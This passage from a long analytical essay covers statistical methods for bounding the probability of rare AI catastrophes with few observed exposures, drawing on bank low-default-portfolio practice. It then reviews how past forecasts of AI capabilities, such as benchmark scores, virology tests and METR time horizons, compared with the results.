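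When models share a safeguard, such as a filter, testing the safeguard can bound the misuse risk of a model that has no record of its own. Misuse causes harm only if an attack gets past the filter and the model then gives enough help. If the filter stops all of 300 independent test attacks, its miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. Even if the developer assumes that the model always gives enough help once an attack gets through, the chance that an attack succeeds is still below 1% at the same confidence.

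But this works only if the filter performs as well with the new model, against the attacks people will actually use. A more capable model might give help in a form the filter doesn't recognise. The filter also has to be on, and a test of the filter itself would not have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's protections.

More often, the developer only believes that the new system is an improvement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues examine this situation for safety-critical software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). Engineers have long used the failure history of old mechanical parts to assess new ones, but they find this harder to justify with software, because a small change to a program can introduce a new fault. Retraining a model can also introduce one.

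Even a small doubt about whether a new system is an improvement can add more to its estimated risk than the old system's record does. Suppose the old system's average risk is 0.3% per exposure, and the developer is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. If it is worse, its risk might be 20%. The new system's average risk is then up to 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.3%, of which 2 percentage points come from the 10% chance that it is worse. Another thousand clean exposures of the old system would hardly change this figure. The developer would do better to find out whether the new system really is no worse.

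### How correlation loosens the bound

The bounds so far assume that cases are independent. Pluto and Tasche repeat their example with an asset correlation of 12%, the lowest that the Basel formula used for companies. With correlation, a year without defaults is weaker evidence of a low default probability, because it may just have been a good year.

| Grade | 95% bound, independent | 95% bound, correlated | 95% bound, correlated, five clean years |
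|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

Correlation makes the one-year bounds about three times looser. The last column is more encouraging. Following the same borrowers for five years lowers the bounds to about an eighth of their one-year values, although there is only five times as much data, because each year brings largely fresh economic conditions. (Pluto and Tasche assume that conditions in neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.3, and describe this choice as partly a matter of taste.)

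Observing more borrowers in the same year lowers the upper bound on the default probability much less if their defaults are correlated. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, calculates bounds for portfolios with a single default. Going from 125 borrowers to 2,000 lowers the 90% bound by a factor of 16 if defaults are independent, but by a factor of less than six if the asset correlation is 24%.

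The rough correction from the previous section gives an idea of how correlation affects the bound for AI models. Thirty-six independent models without an event would give a 95% upper bound of 8%. If they came from six developers and counted as ten independent cases, the bound would be 26%. Ten attempts to misuse one model are probably also correlated, because all may have failed for the same reason, such as a filter that nobody has yet learned to evade. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as fewer than two independent attempts, and the bound would be about 80%.

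Developers seldom know the correlation between test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows engineers how to include their doubts about independence in the calculation and see how much those doubts change the result. This seems better than assuming a single value for the correlation.

### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the data arrived. Bayes' formula combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. The mean of the posterior is a natural single estimate of p.

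The simplest prior treats every p between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. After k events in n independent cases, the average is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Ten clean exposures therefore give 1/12, or 8.3%, and 300 give 0.33%. Tasche also considers a prior that leans slightly towards high values, with a density proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − p). Under this prior, the posterior average is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1), or 9.1% after ten clean exposures.

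Tasche proves that, if the cases are independent, the upper confidence bound at level γ is exactly the value that p stays below with probability γ under the second prior. A statistician who rejects priors and reports a 95% bound of 26% therefore gets the same number as a Bayesian who starts out slightly pessimistic. The two methods differ mainly in whether they report the average of nearly the same distribution or a point near its upper end.

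The estimate from a uniform prior depends on the choice of unit, so the prior isn't neutral. After one year without an event, a developer who treats the year as a single exposure gets a 33% chance of an event in the next year, while one who counts 365 daily exposures gets 50%. The upper limit of the prior matters too. Tasche suggests that banks can assume a probability of default of at most 10%, which makes almost no difference with a thousand borrowers. With ten event-free exposures, the same assumption would halve the estimate from 8.3% to 4.1%. For a model with no exposures, it would lower the estimate from 50% to 5% without any evidence.

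### Expert priors

Kiefer (2007) argues in *The Probability Approach to Default Probabilities* that banks should use a prior that reflects what experts know. Kiefer asked an experienced industry expert about a group of mid-risk loans. The expert put the probability of default at 1%, with a 50% chance that it was between 0.75% and 1.25%. With ten borrowers and no defaults, this prior gives an estimate of 1.0%, while the 90% upper confidence bound, which does not use the prior, is 20.6%. A 20.6% probability of default is implausible for ordinary mid-risk loans, so Kiefer's estimate is better for them.

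Kiefer also objects that confidence bounds are incoherent, meaning that they don't combine as probabilities must. With five defaults among 100 borrowers, the 90% upper bound is 9.1% for the probability of default and 97.5% for the probability of survival, which add up to more than 100%. This is a fair criticism of a bank that treats the bound as its best estimate of the default probability, but it applies less to a bank that uses the bound only as a limit, since two upper limits needn't add up to 100%.

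Data may hardly change an estimate that starts from an expert's prior. Kiefer's expert was so confident that the prior carries as much weight as data on about 650 borrowers. Five defaults among 100 borrowers, when the expert expected one, raise the estimate only to 1.6%. With a less confident hypothetical expert, the estimate would rise to 2.6%. If Kiefer's expert was wrong about the loans, the bank would take years to find out.

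The expert's confidence was reasonable because people have observed thousands of such loans. No comparable record exists for AI models with dangerous abilities, and experts on AI risk disagree widely. A developer who used one confident expert's prior would be adopting that expert's opinion, and ten exposures without an event would do little to test it.

### Taking the worst of many priors

One option is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and leaves the rest of the prior open. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works with a collection of priors and reports the worst result that any of them gives.

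A developer could take those beliefs from its capability tests. In an earlier example, the chance that a model had a dangerous ability was 30% before testing, about 18% after it failed a hurried test and about 2% after it failed a thorough one. Suppose a model without the ability poses no risk, and the developer claims to know nothing about how risky a model with the ability would be.

| Evidence about the ability | Worst-case chance of an event at the next exposure, no record | The same after ten clean exposures |
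|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Failed a hurried test | 18% | 0.7% |
| Failed a thorough test | 2% | 0.07% |

With no record, the worst case is that a model with the ability causes the event every time. Ten exposures without the event rule that out, and the worst case becomes a risk of about 9% per exposure if the model has the ability. A risk of that size is still high enough to matter, and ten exposures without the event would be unsurprising.

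Ten clean exposures count for nothing in the first row because, with no starting belief specified, the collection includes the prior of somebody who was already certain that the risk was very high and who attributes the clean record to luck. The other rows show that tests and clean exposures are much more informative together than either is alone. They also show how much the figures depend on the 30% and on the quality of the test. If the thorough test would have caught the ability only half the time, the correct figures are those in the second row, which are ten times higher.

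### Which confidence level to choose

A developer that reports a confidence bound has to choose the confidence level, γ. After ten exposures with no events, the bound is 6.7% at 50% confidence, 13% at 75% and 26% at 95%. With a cost-loss cutoff of 10%, the developer would add the safeguard at 75% or 95% confidence but not at 50%. It could therefore get either decision by choosing the level after seeing these numbers.

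Pluto and Tasche argue for moderate confidence levels in banking. The usual alternative, setting the PD to the average of past default rates, also has a considerable chance of being too low, so they see little reason to demand far more caution from banks with few defaults. They also reject the argument that low levels are enough because the capital formula already allows for bad years, since that allowance doesn't protect against a mistaken PD.

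Tasche reports in a later paper that institutions and their supervisors often argue about which confidence level to use, and proposes the Bayesian average to end these arguments. In his examples, the average usually lies between the 50% and 75% bounds when defaults are independent and between the 75% and 90% bounds when they are strongly correlated. The estimate therefore becomes more cautious when the data are less reliable, and nobody has to pick a confidence level. Institutions and supervisors would then argue about the prior and the correlation instead, as the examples above show, but those are at least questions about the world.

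The cost-loss rule also uses the average, and its cutoff already reflects the size of the loss, so adding a 95% bound would count some of the caution twice. But this argument depends on the quality of the prior. A developer with hundreds of relevant exposures can use the average with some confidence. A developer with ten exposures and no prior that outsiders would accept should also report the 95% bound, so that others can see how high a probability is still consistent with the record.

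### What bank supervisors advise

Under *Internal ratings based (IRB) approaches*, from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, a bank with 20 or fewer defaults and no reliable external data should estimate probabilities of default from the upper bound of a confidence interval, choosing the confidence level itself. It must allow for dependence between borrowers and between years, and then adjust the result if the years it observed were unusually good.

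The Basel Committee, a group of international bank supervisors, published a newsletter, *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005), to answer banks' questions about loans that rarely default. The Committee's current advice, in *Credit risk* (2026), is that a shortage of defaults doesn't automatically bar a bank from using its own ratings, but the bank should look for evidence elsewhere. It can pool data with other banks, merge grades or analyse several years together. If an estimate is too unreliable to use directly, the bank can put the upper bound into the capital formula instead. It should also compare its ratings with agency ratings, expert opinion and market prices.

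AI developers could use some of these methods. They could pool their records of serious misuse attempts, if they agree on what counts as one, and ask outside evaluators to estimate the same risks independently. They could not check their estimates against market prices, because there is no market price for the chance that a model helps somebody make a weapon.

The Committee's most useful suggestion for AI may be the proxy event. Some borrowers, such as banks, rarely default because somebody rescues them first. A lender can then count a fall to the lowest rating above default as a default when developing its ranking. The Committee adds that the lender must still calibrate these ratings to actual defaults. An AI developer could likewise count near misses, in which a model gave an attacker real help but the attack failed for other reasons. The developer could use these to rank models by risk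 long before a catastrophe happens, but to get a probability of catastrophe, it would also have to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe.

### Are such bounds too loose to guide action?

Kiefer's complaint that confidence bounds overstate risk applies more strongly to AI. A bound of 26% or 100% is above almost any cutoff for a catastrophe, so a developer who acted on it would restrict every new model whatever the tests showed, and wouldn't need to calculate the bound. At a cutoff of 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 independent exposures without a catastrophe before it could lift the restrictions, and no model stays the newest long enough to accumulate that many.

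The objection is correct that the bound alone can't settle these decisions, but the bound is still useful against the common argument that a new model is probably safe because no earlier model has caused a disaster. It shows that this record is compatible with almost any risk. A developer who believes the risk is 0.1% must be relying on something else, and can present that evidence for others to examine.

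*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts that researchers in the 1990s pointed out that it was impractical to run enough test flights to demonstrate the safety levels required of civil aircraft. Part of the confidence in an aircraft's safety had to come from sources other than safe operation, which might include its design and the way its software was built. AI developers understand the inner workings of their models much less well than engineers understand aircraft, so they have to rely more on capability tests and safeguards.

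For frequent failures, such as a filter's misses, the bounds are tight enough to act on. For rarer events, a developer can collect exposures gradually. The same paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as exposures accumulate without an event. For example, the model that failed only a hurried test has an 18% chance of having the ability, so releasing it to everyone at once would carry a worst-case 18% chance of an event. If the developer first ran a trial in which no event occurred, then allowed ten times as many exposures as in the trial, the worst-case chance in that next stage would be about 13%. Allowing only as many exposures as in the trial would lower it to about 5%. These figures assume that exposures in the trial resemble later ones. But early users are usually people the developer trusts, and a serious plot can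 take months, so a few weeks without an event may include hardly any real exposures.

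## How past forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Nobody can yet check an estimate of catastrophic risk against events, but some forecasts of what AI models will be able to do can be checked every year. People have published such forecasts, with dates and probabilities, since about 2019. They are similar to the forecasts that developers are asked to make under the EU's code of practice, so their record gives some idea of how much to trust the developers' forecasts.

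### Scoring a level or a date

Most of these forecasts predict either a level, such as the best benchmark score on a given day, or the date when models will first reach some score. A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a best guess. Out of 100 ranges given with 80% confidence, about 80 should contain the result. The share of ranges that do contain it is called coverage.

Coverage is easy to manipulate, because a forecaster can make eight ranges absurdly wide and two absurdly narrow. A proper score for ranges also takes account of their width:

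interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the result fell outside

Here α is the share of results that should fall outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, and each percentage point by which the result misses the range adds 10 to the score. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% range of 50–70% for a benchmark result and another gives 30–90%. If the result is 65%, they score 20 and 60, the widths of their ranges. If it is 82%, the first scores 20 + 10 × 12 = 140 and the second still scores 60.

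An analyst can find the direction of a forecaster's errors by checking where each result fell in the forecaster's distribution. Over many questions, the results will be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles if the forecaster is well calibrated. If they cluster near the top, the forecasts were too low.

Forecasts of dates are harder to score because the milestones that arrive early are resolved first. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten milestones a median date of 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Typically, two will have arrived by then. Anyone who reviews only the resolved forecasts will find two milestones that arrived at least three years before the median, and may conclude that the forecaster was far too slow. It is fairer to choose a date in advance and compare the probabilities given for that date with the share of all ten milestones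 that have arrived by then. The Brier score can then be used as it is for any yes-or-no forecast.

Errors in AI forecasts also tend to be correlated. If a new training method raises scores everywhere, forecasts for twenty benchmarks will all be too low. Under the rough correction used earlier for related cases, twenty questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.9 independent questions (20 ÷ [1 + 19 × 0.5]). Adding forecasters doesn't solve this, because 400 people's answers to one question are all scored against the same result.

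### Mathematics problems and exam questions

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned one of the earliest AI forecasting contests in August 2021. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) compares the forecasts with the results. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by predicting the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the record was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than the forecasters expected, and resistance to deliberately altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

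The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the record at closing would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. When progress comes in jumps, the size of an error on a fixed date can depend heavily on luck. But timing doesn't fully explain the forecasters' error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, to predict the MATH score in 2026, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast even for that year.

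Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published distributions for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of those distributions for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about equally well, but on Hypermind the MMLU result was again far outside the predicted range. Two questions are too few to establish that anyone is calibrated, but the results show that some forecasters adjusted after a large surprise.

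The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament that summer and autumn, with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on other questions. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, according to Steinhardt. The record had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, including many that were not about AI. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

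Forecasting errors were less uniform in an older tournament, for which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by then. The results were spread evenly over the forecast percentiles, as they would be if the forecasts were well calibrated. But this was partly because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and publications. A developer who cares about capabilities should therefore look at the errors for capabilities alone.

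### Agent benchmarks at the end of 2025

Two sets of forecasts from around the start of 2025 covered some of the same benchmarks, so they can be compared directly. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, made one set by extrapolating a trend. They fitted a straight line relating leading models' release dates to their Elo ratings, which come from users' votes on pairs of answers, and then an S-shaped curve relating Elo rating to benchmark score.

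The other set comes from a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, mostly followers of the AI Digest. Half of the respondents expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
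| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | None | 40% | 40.7% |

For the trend forecasts in the first two rows, Pimpale and colleagues assumed that developers put a lot of work into their tools and prompts. For a simple setup, the forecasts were only 54% and 55%. The RE-Bench comparison is rough because the forecast is based on tests with little elicitation and the result covers five of the seven tasks.

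The survey medians did well on everything except the two benchmarks closest to hacking and computer use. The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored about 24% on the benchmark. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. On Cybench, some respondents expected developers not to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous, so forecasts of published scores also depended on guesses about what companies would publish.

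Many respondents also gave 80% ranges. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The share varied from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench. With only five results, all from the same year of progress, the 81% is weak evidence about the next year. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58% of the ranges contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion.

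Before using their method, Pimpale and colleagues tested it on past data, where its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points. On the three forecasts in the table, the typical error was about 17 points, if 1.67, the highest RE-Bench score they thought possible, counts as 100%. They had warned that some test periods were only two months long and that the method ignored a new way of improving models, letting them reason for longer before answering. The three forecasts also depend on the same line relating dates to Elo ratings, so an error in that line would affect all of them.

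The forecasts gave wide ranges for dates. The best guess for when a model would match the expert score on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Models had matched it by the end of 2025, which was inside the range but about a year earlier than the best guess. For a score of 90% on Cybench, the range began in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations that month, had essentially reached the ceiling of the test, which puts the result at the very start of the range. A range of nearly eight years can be well calibrated and still be of little use to a company deciding when to finish its safeguards.

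### Forecasting a company's own risk levels

The AI Digest survey also included questions much closer to the decisions in a safety framework. For each of four risk areas, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models during 2025.

| Area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
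| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier score of the three resolved forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the three events were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance of all three happening. The chance was higher if a generally stronger model would have raised several ratings at once, so this is only mild evidence that the forecasts were too low.

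The biology row is the most interesting, because it concerns a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help people without expert training. But OpenAI first applied the High level in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. A respondent could have been right about the ability and wrong about how cautious the company would be. A developer that forecasts its own threshold crossings needs to record which of the two it is forecasting. (The persuasion row shows another way to lose an outcome: a developer can revise its framework before the answer arrives.)

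### Virology: too slow on paper, too fast in the laboratory

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, participants also forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

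This is the clearest large forecasting error on a dangerous capability. But date forecasts will always have some capabilities arriving earlier than predicted, so the other milestones matter too. The study covered thirteen capability scenarios, and the Institute lists one other ability as probably achieved by mid-2025. Without the probabilities that participants gave for 2025, nobody can calculate how surprising two early arrivals should have been.

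Part of the error was in judging what AI could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own expertise. The first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had been out since February 2024. Participants who didn't know this based their forecasts on a mistaken view of current capabilities. A developer that has just tested its own model doesn't have this problem, so its forecasts could well be better than the experts'.

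The same institute later recorded a large error in the other direction. Before the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices came out, it collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The trial measured how many novices completed three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
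| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77, so they are imprecise. But if the true success rate with language models had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been less than 1%. Parry and colleagues found that the superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst. That order seems robust, but the size of the gaps between the groups is uncertain because each group had so few people.

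Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. This fairly describes benchmark scores, but the laboratory trial is a serious exception, because success in the laboratory is much closer to harm than a test score is. A developer that raised all its forecasts to correct for past underestimates would have made its laboratory forecast worse. Errors about test scores and errors about what people can do with a model need separate records.

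### METR's time horizon

METR estimated early on that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* puts the more recent growth at about tenfold a year. Over two years, the older rate gives about 11-fold growth and the newer rate about 100-fold, so forecasts based on the older trend would soon have been far too low.

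Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the measurements. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2023 is 165 days on the old set of tasks and 131 days on the new one, although the models are mostly the same. Costa's comparison of seven models on both versions, mentioned earlier, found that each doubling on the old version was about 1.2 doublings on the new one, which would shorten 165 days to about 137. The change of tasks could therefore explain most of the difference between METR's two figures, but it doesn't explain why both are shorter than seven months.

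*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a blog post from early 2026, reviews a personal forecast of the 50% time horizon at the end of that year. The forecast had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had already reached about 12 hours. *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, by the security company Flare, gives 16 hours for Mythos, which puts it between the forecast's 20th and 80th percentiles long before the end of the year.

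It may be hard to say how this forecast turned out. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so few are long enough to measure a 24-hour horizon. The blog post adds that models have nearly reached the ceiling of the benchmark, which makes the estimates noisier. METR also skips some models, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a model may reach a given level before METR first measures one above it.

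### Seven months ahead of trend

A residual is the gap between an observation and a fitted trend. Epoch AI measured one for hacking by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, into a single index. It fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. To express a gap in months, an analyst divides it by the slope:

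months ahead of trend = (score − trend at the release date) ÷ rise in the trend per month

If the index normally rises by one point a month and the line predicts 150 for April, a model that scores 157 is seven months ahead. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

Measuring forecast error in months is useful because a developer can compare the error with the time it needs to build safeguards. In March 2026, a developer relying on the trend line would have expected this ability around November, but it arrived in April. That gap applies only to writing exploits. Epoch AI found much less clear evidence of a jump in finding new flaws, because companies began spending far more on the search at the same time.

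Seven months is not a reliable estimate of the typical error. Epoch AI examined Mythos because Anthropic had announced a leap, and models that attract attention for being exceptional tend to have large residuals. But Mythos may not have been an isolated outlier. Epoch AI's later update, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend. When several models in a row are above the trend line, the trend has probably become steeper.

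*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It reports that the British government now estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, down from an earlier estimate of eight. If the pace of progress doubles and a forecaster doesn't notice, the forecast falls one month further behind with each month that passes. After seven months, the residual would be as large as that of Mythos.

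Extrapolating from past trends has worked better for general ability than for hacking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an index of the kind explained in the section on ranking, and finds that an extrapolation made in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated later progress. A developer worried about hacking therefore can't assume that its forecast errors will be as small as those for the general index.

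### Medians of 2047 and 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers given between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, almost 90% of the increase expected by the end of the year had occurred within 18 days. Mythos Preview already existed when the survey opened, so the panel's error was again partly about what AI could already do.

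In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Institute defined such intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' even-odds date moves to roughly 2057.

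These dates may be much too late, but the record so far, including the near-term surprises, can't show that yet. Somebody can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that doing a whole job will take decades longer. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance.

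A shorter-range forecast from the panel will be more informative. The median expert expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires the 80% horizon to double about 1.4 times. If it grows at the rates METR has found for the 50% horizon, that will take six to ten months from May 2026. The experts' date is therefore right only if growth slows sharply. If it doesn't, the error will be clear within about a year, provided METR has enough long tasks to measure the horizon.

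Other forecasts will take much longer to check. In the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Such an event would support these forecasts if it happened soon, but its absence can't count fully against them until 2051.

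### Forecasting an ability while a model is in training

All these forecasts used only dates and scores. A developer can also look inside a model as it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether doing so gives a usable warning. The models were small enough that one graphics card could handle all the work.

Induction is the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has occurred once, a model with this ability predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. The ability tends to appear suddenly during training, usually after a simpler component forms that looks back at the previous word. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting values, and recorded when the component and the ability appeared. Another 15 models could not acquire the ability because their training text had no repetition or they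 had too few layers.

The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the component gave a median warning of 975 steps. The component's timing ranked the models in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss, the usual measure of how well a model is learning, ranked them equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. Signals with the same ranking quality can therefore give developers very different amounts of time to act.

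Howe used half of the 30 models to set the width of a 90% range and tested it on the other half. All 15 results fell inside the range. Howe then tested the range on new models, with the rule fixed in advance. It contained all 10 results for a wider model with less repetition in its text, and 9 of 10 for a different artificial language.

Howe then tried to make the rule fail. In a language where looking at the previous word was useful for its own sake, the component formed in ten models that could never learn induction, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Requiring an early change in behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, more than doubled the warning time, so adding a fixed 975 steps no longer predicted when the ability would appear. A proportional rule still worked, with the ability appearing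 at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came (range 1.11 to 1.36). In a final test at a new learning rate, all five results fell within this range. For example, if the warning came after five months of training, the ability would be expected at about six months, and probably between 5.6 and 6.8.

The ranges contained 39 of 40 results, where 36 were expected. The corrected rule gave no false alarms in 33 models that could not learn the ability, which puts its false alarm rate below about 9% at 95% confidence if those models are independent. These are good results, and Howe also published the failures, which most forecasters do not do.

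The study's results don't transfer directly to the largest models, as Howe acknowledges. The study covers one ability with a known precursor, and nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities. A leading developer trains each large model once, so it has no repeated runs from which to set a range and no comparison models that lack the ability. It also changes its training methods often, and such a change made the first version of the rule fail. The study's most practical idea may be its use of models deliberately blocked from gaining the ability. A developer could train small models this way to test whether a warning sign also appears when the dangerous ability does not.

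### The data behind the forecasts

Forecasters outside the AI companies have very little data. Costa audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 for 62 selected systems and found only seven with both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 systems whose developers keep the weights private, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR horizon. Forecasters who want to predict time horizons from computing power therefore have seven data points, all from before 2026.

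The measurements also come from few sources. METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Costa calculates that this concentration makes the record equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks happen to suit AI models unusually well, most forecasts built on the public record and most of the outcomes used to check them will share the resulting error, so a backtest will look better than it should.

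Changing benchmarks also makes progress harder to track. Costa estimates that researchers would need to run both the old and new tests on about 23 to 31 systems to detect a 10% difference in how they measure progress. The comparisons in the audit had six or seven. Costa asks forecasters to state the test version, the tools and budget, the sources and how they depend on each other, and a scoring plan fixed in advance. Developers could meet this standard more easily than the people who currently publish forecasts, because they know their own computing power and can rerun old tests on new models.

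### Did forecasters get the order right?

A developer that watches for precursor abilities gets a warning even when its forecast dates are wrong, but only if the precursor appears before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can guarantee that it will. It would therefore be useful to know whether forecasters have predicted the order of milestones better than the dates.

The survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 ranked the four benchmarks with percentage scores, from highest to lowest, as SWE-bench, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. Cybench finished just ahead of SWE-bench, but the rest of the order was correct, so the survey got five of the six pairs right. However, the scores after o3's release were already in the forecast order, so assuming no change would have worked equally well, and the survey shows no particular skill at ordering. Pimpale and colleagues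 expected SWE-bench to reach 90% about nine months before Cybench, but the two were almost level at the end of 2025.

Forecasts about biology seem to have put two capabilities in the wrong order. Participants in one study expected AI to match top virologists on a written test only after 2030, while participants in another expected language models to more than double novices' success in the laboratory by mid-2025. AI matched the virologists first, and the laboratory trial found no benefit to novices. However, the forecasts came from different groups, and nobody asked either group which capability would come first.

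Howe's evidence is better on this point, though it comes from observation rather than forecasts. In seven series of public models from three families, the simple component always appeared before the ability that uses it. That dependence explains the order, but no similar dependence guarantees that a model will pass a virology test before it can guide a novice through an experiment.

Past forecasts don't show whether forecasters are better at predicting the order in which AI abilities appear than the dates. Most surveys cover each milestone in a separate question, and many milestones have only one known date or none. Comparing the two skills would require forecasters to state the probability that one named ability will appear before another, and someone to test for both abilities often enough to see which came first.

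## How a threshold-based framework could validate its forecasts

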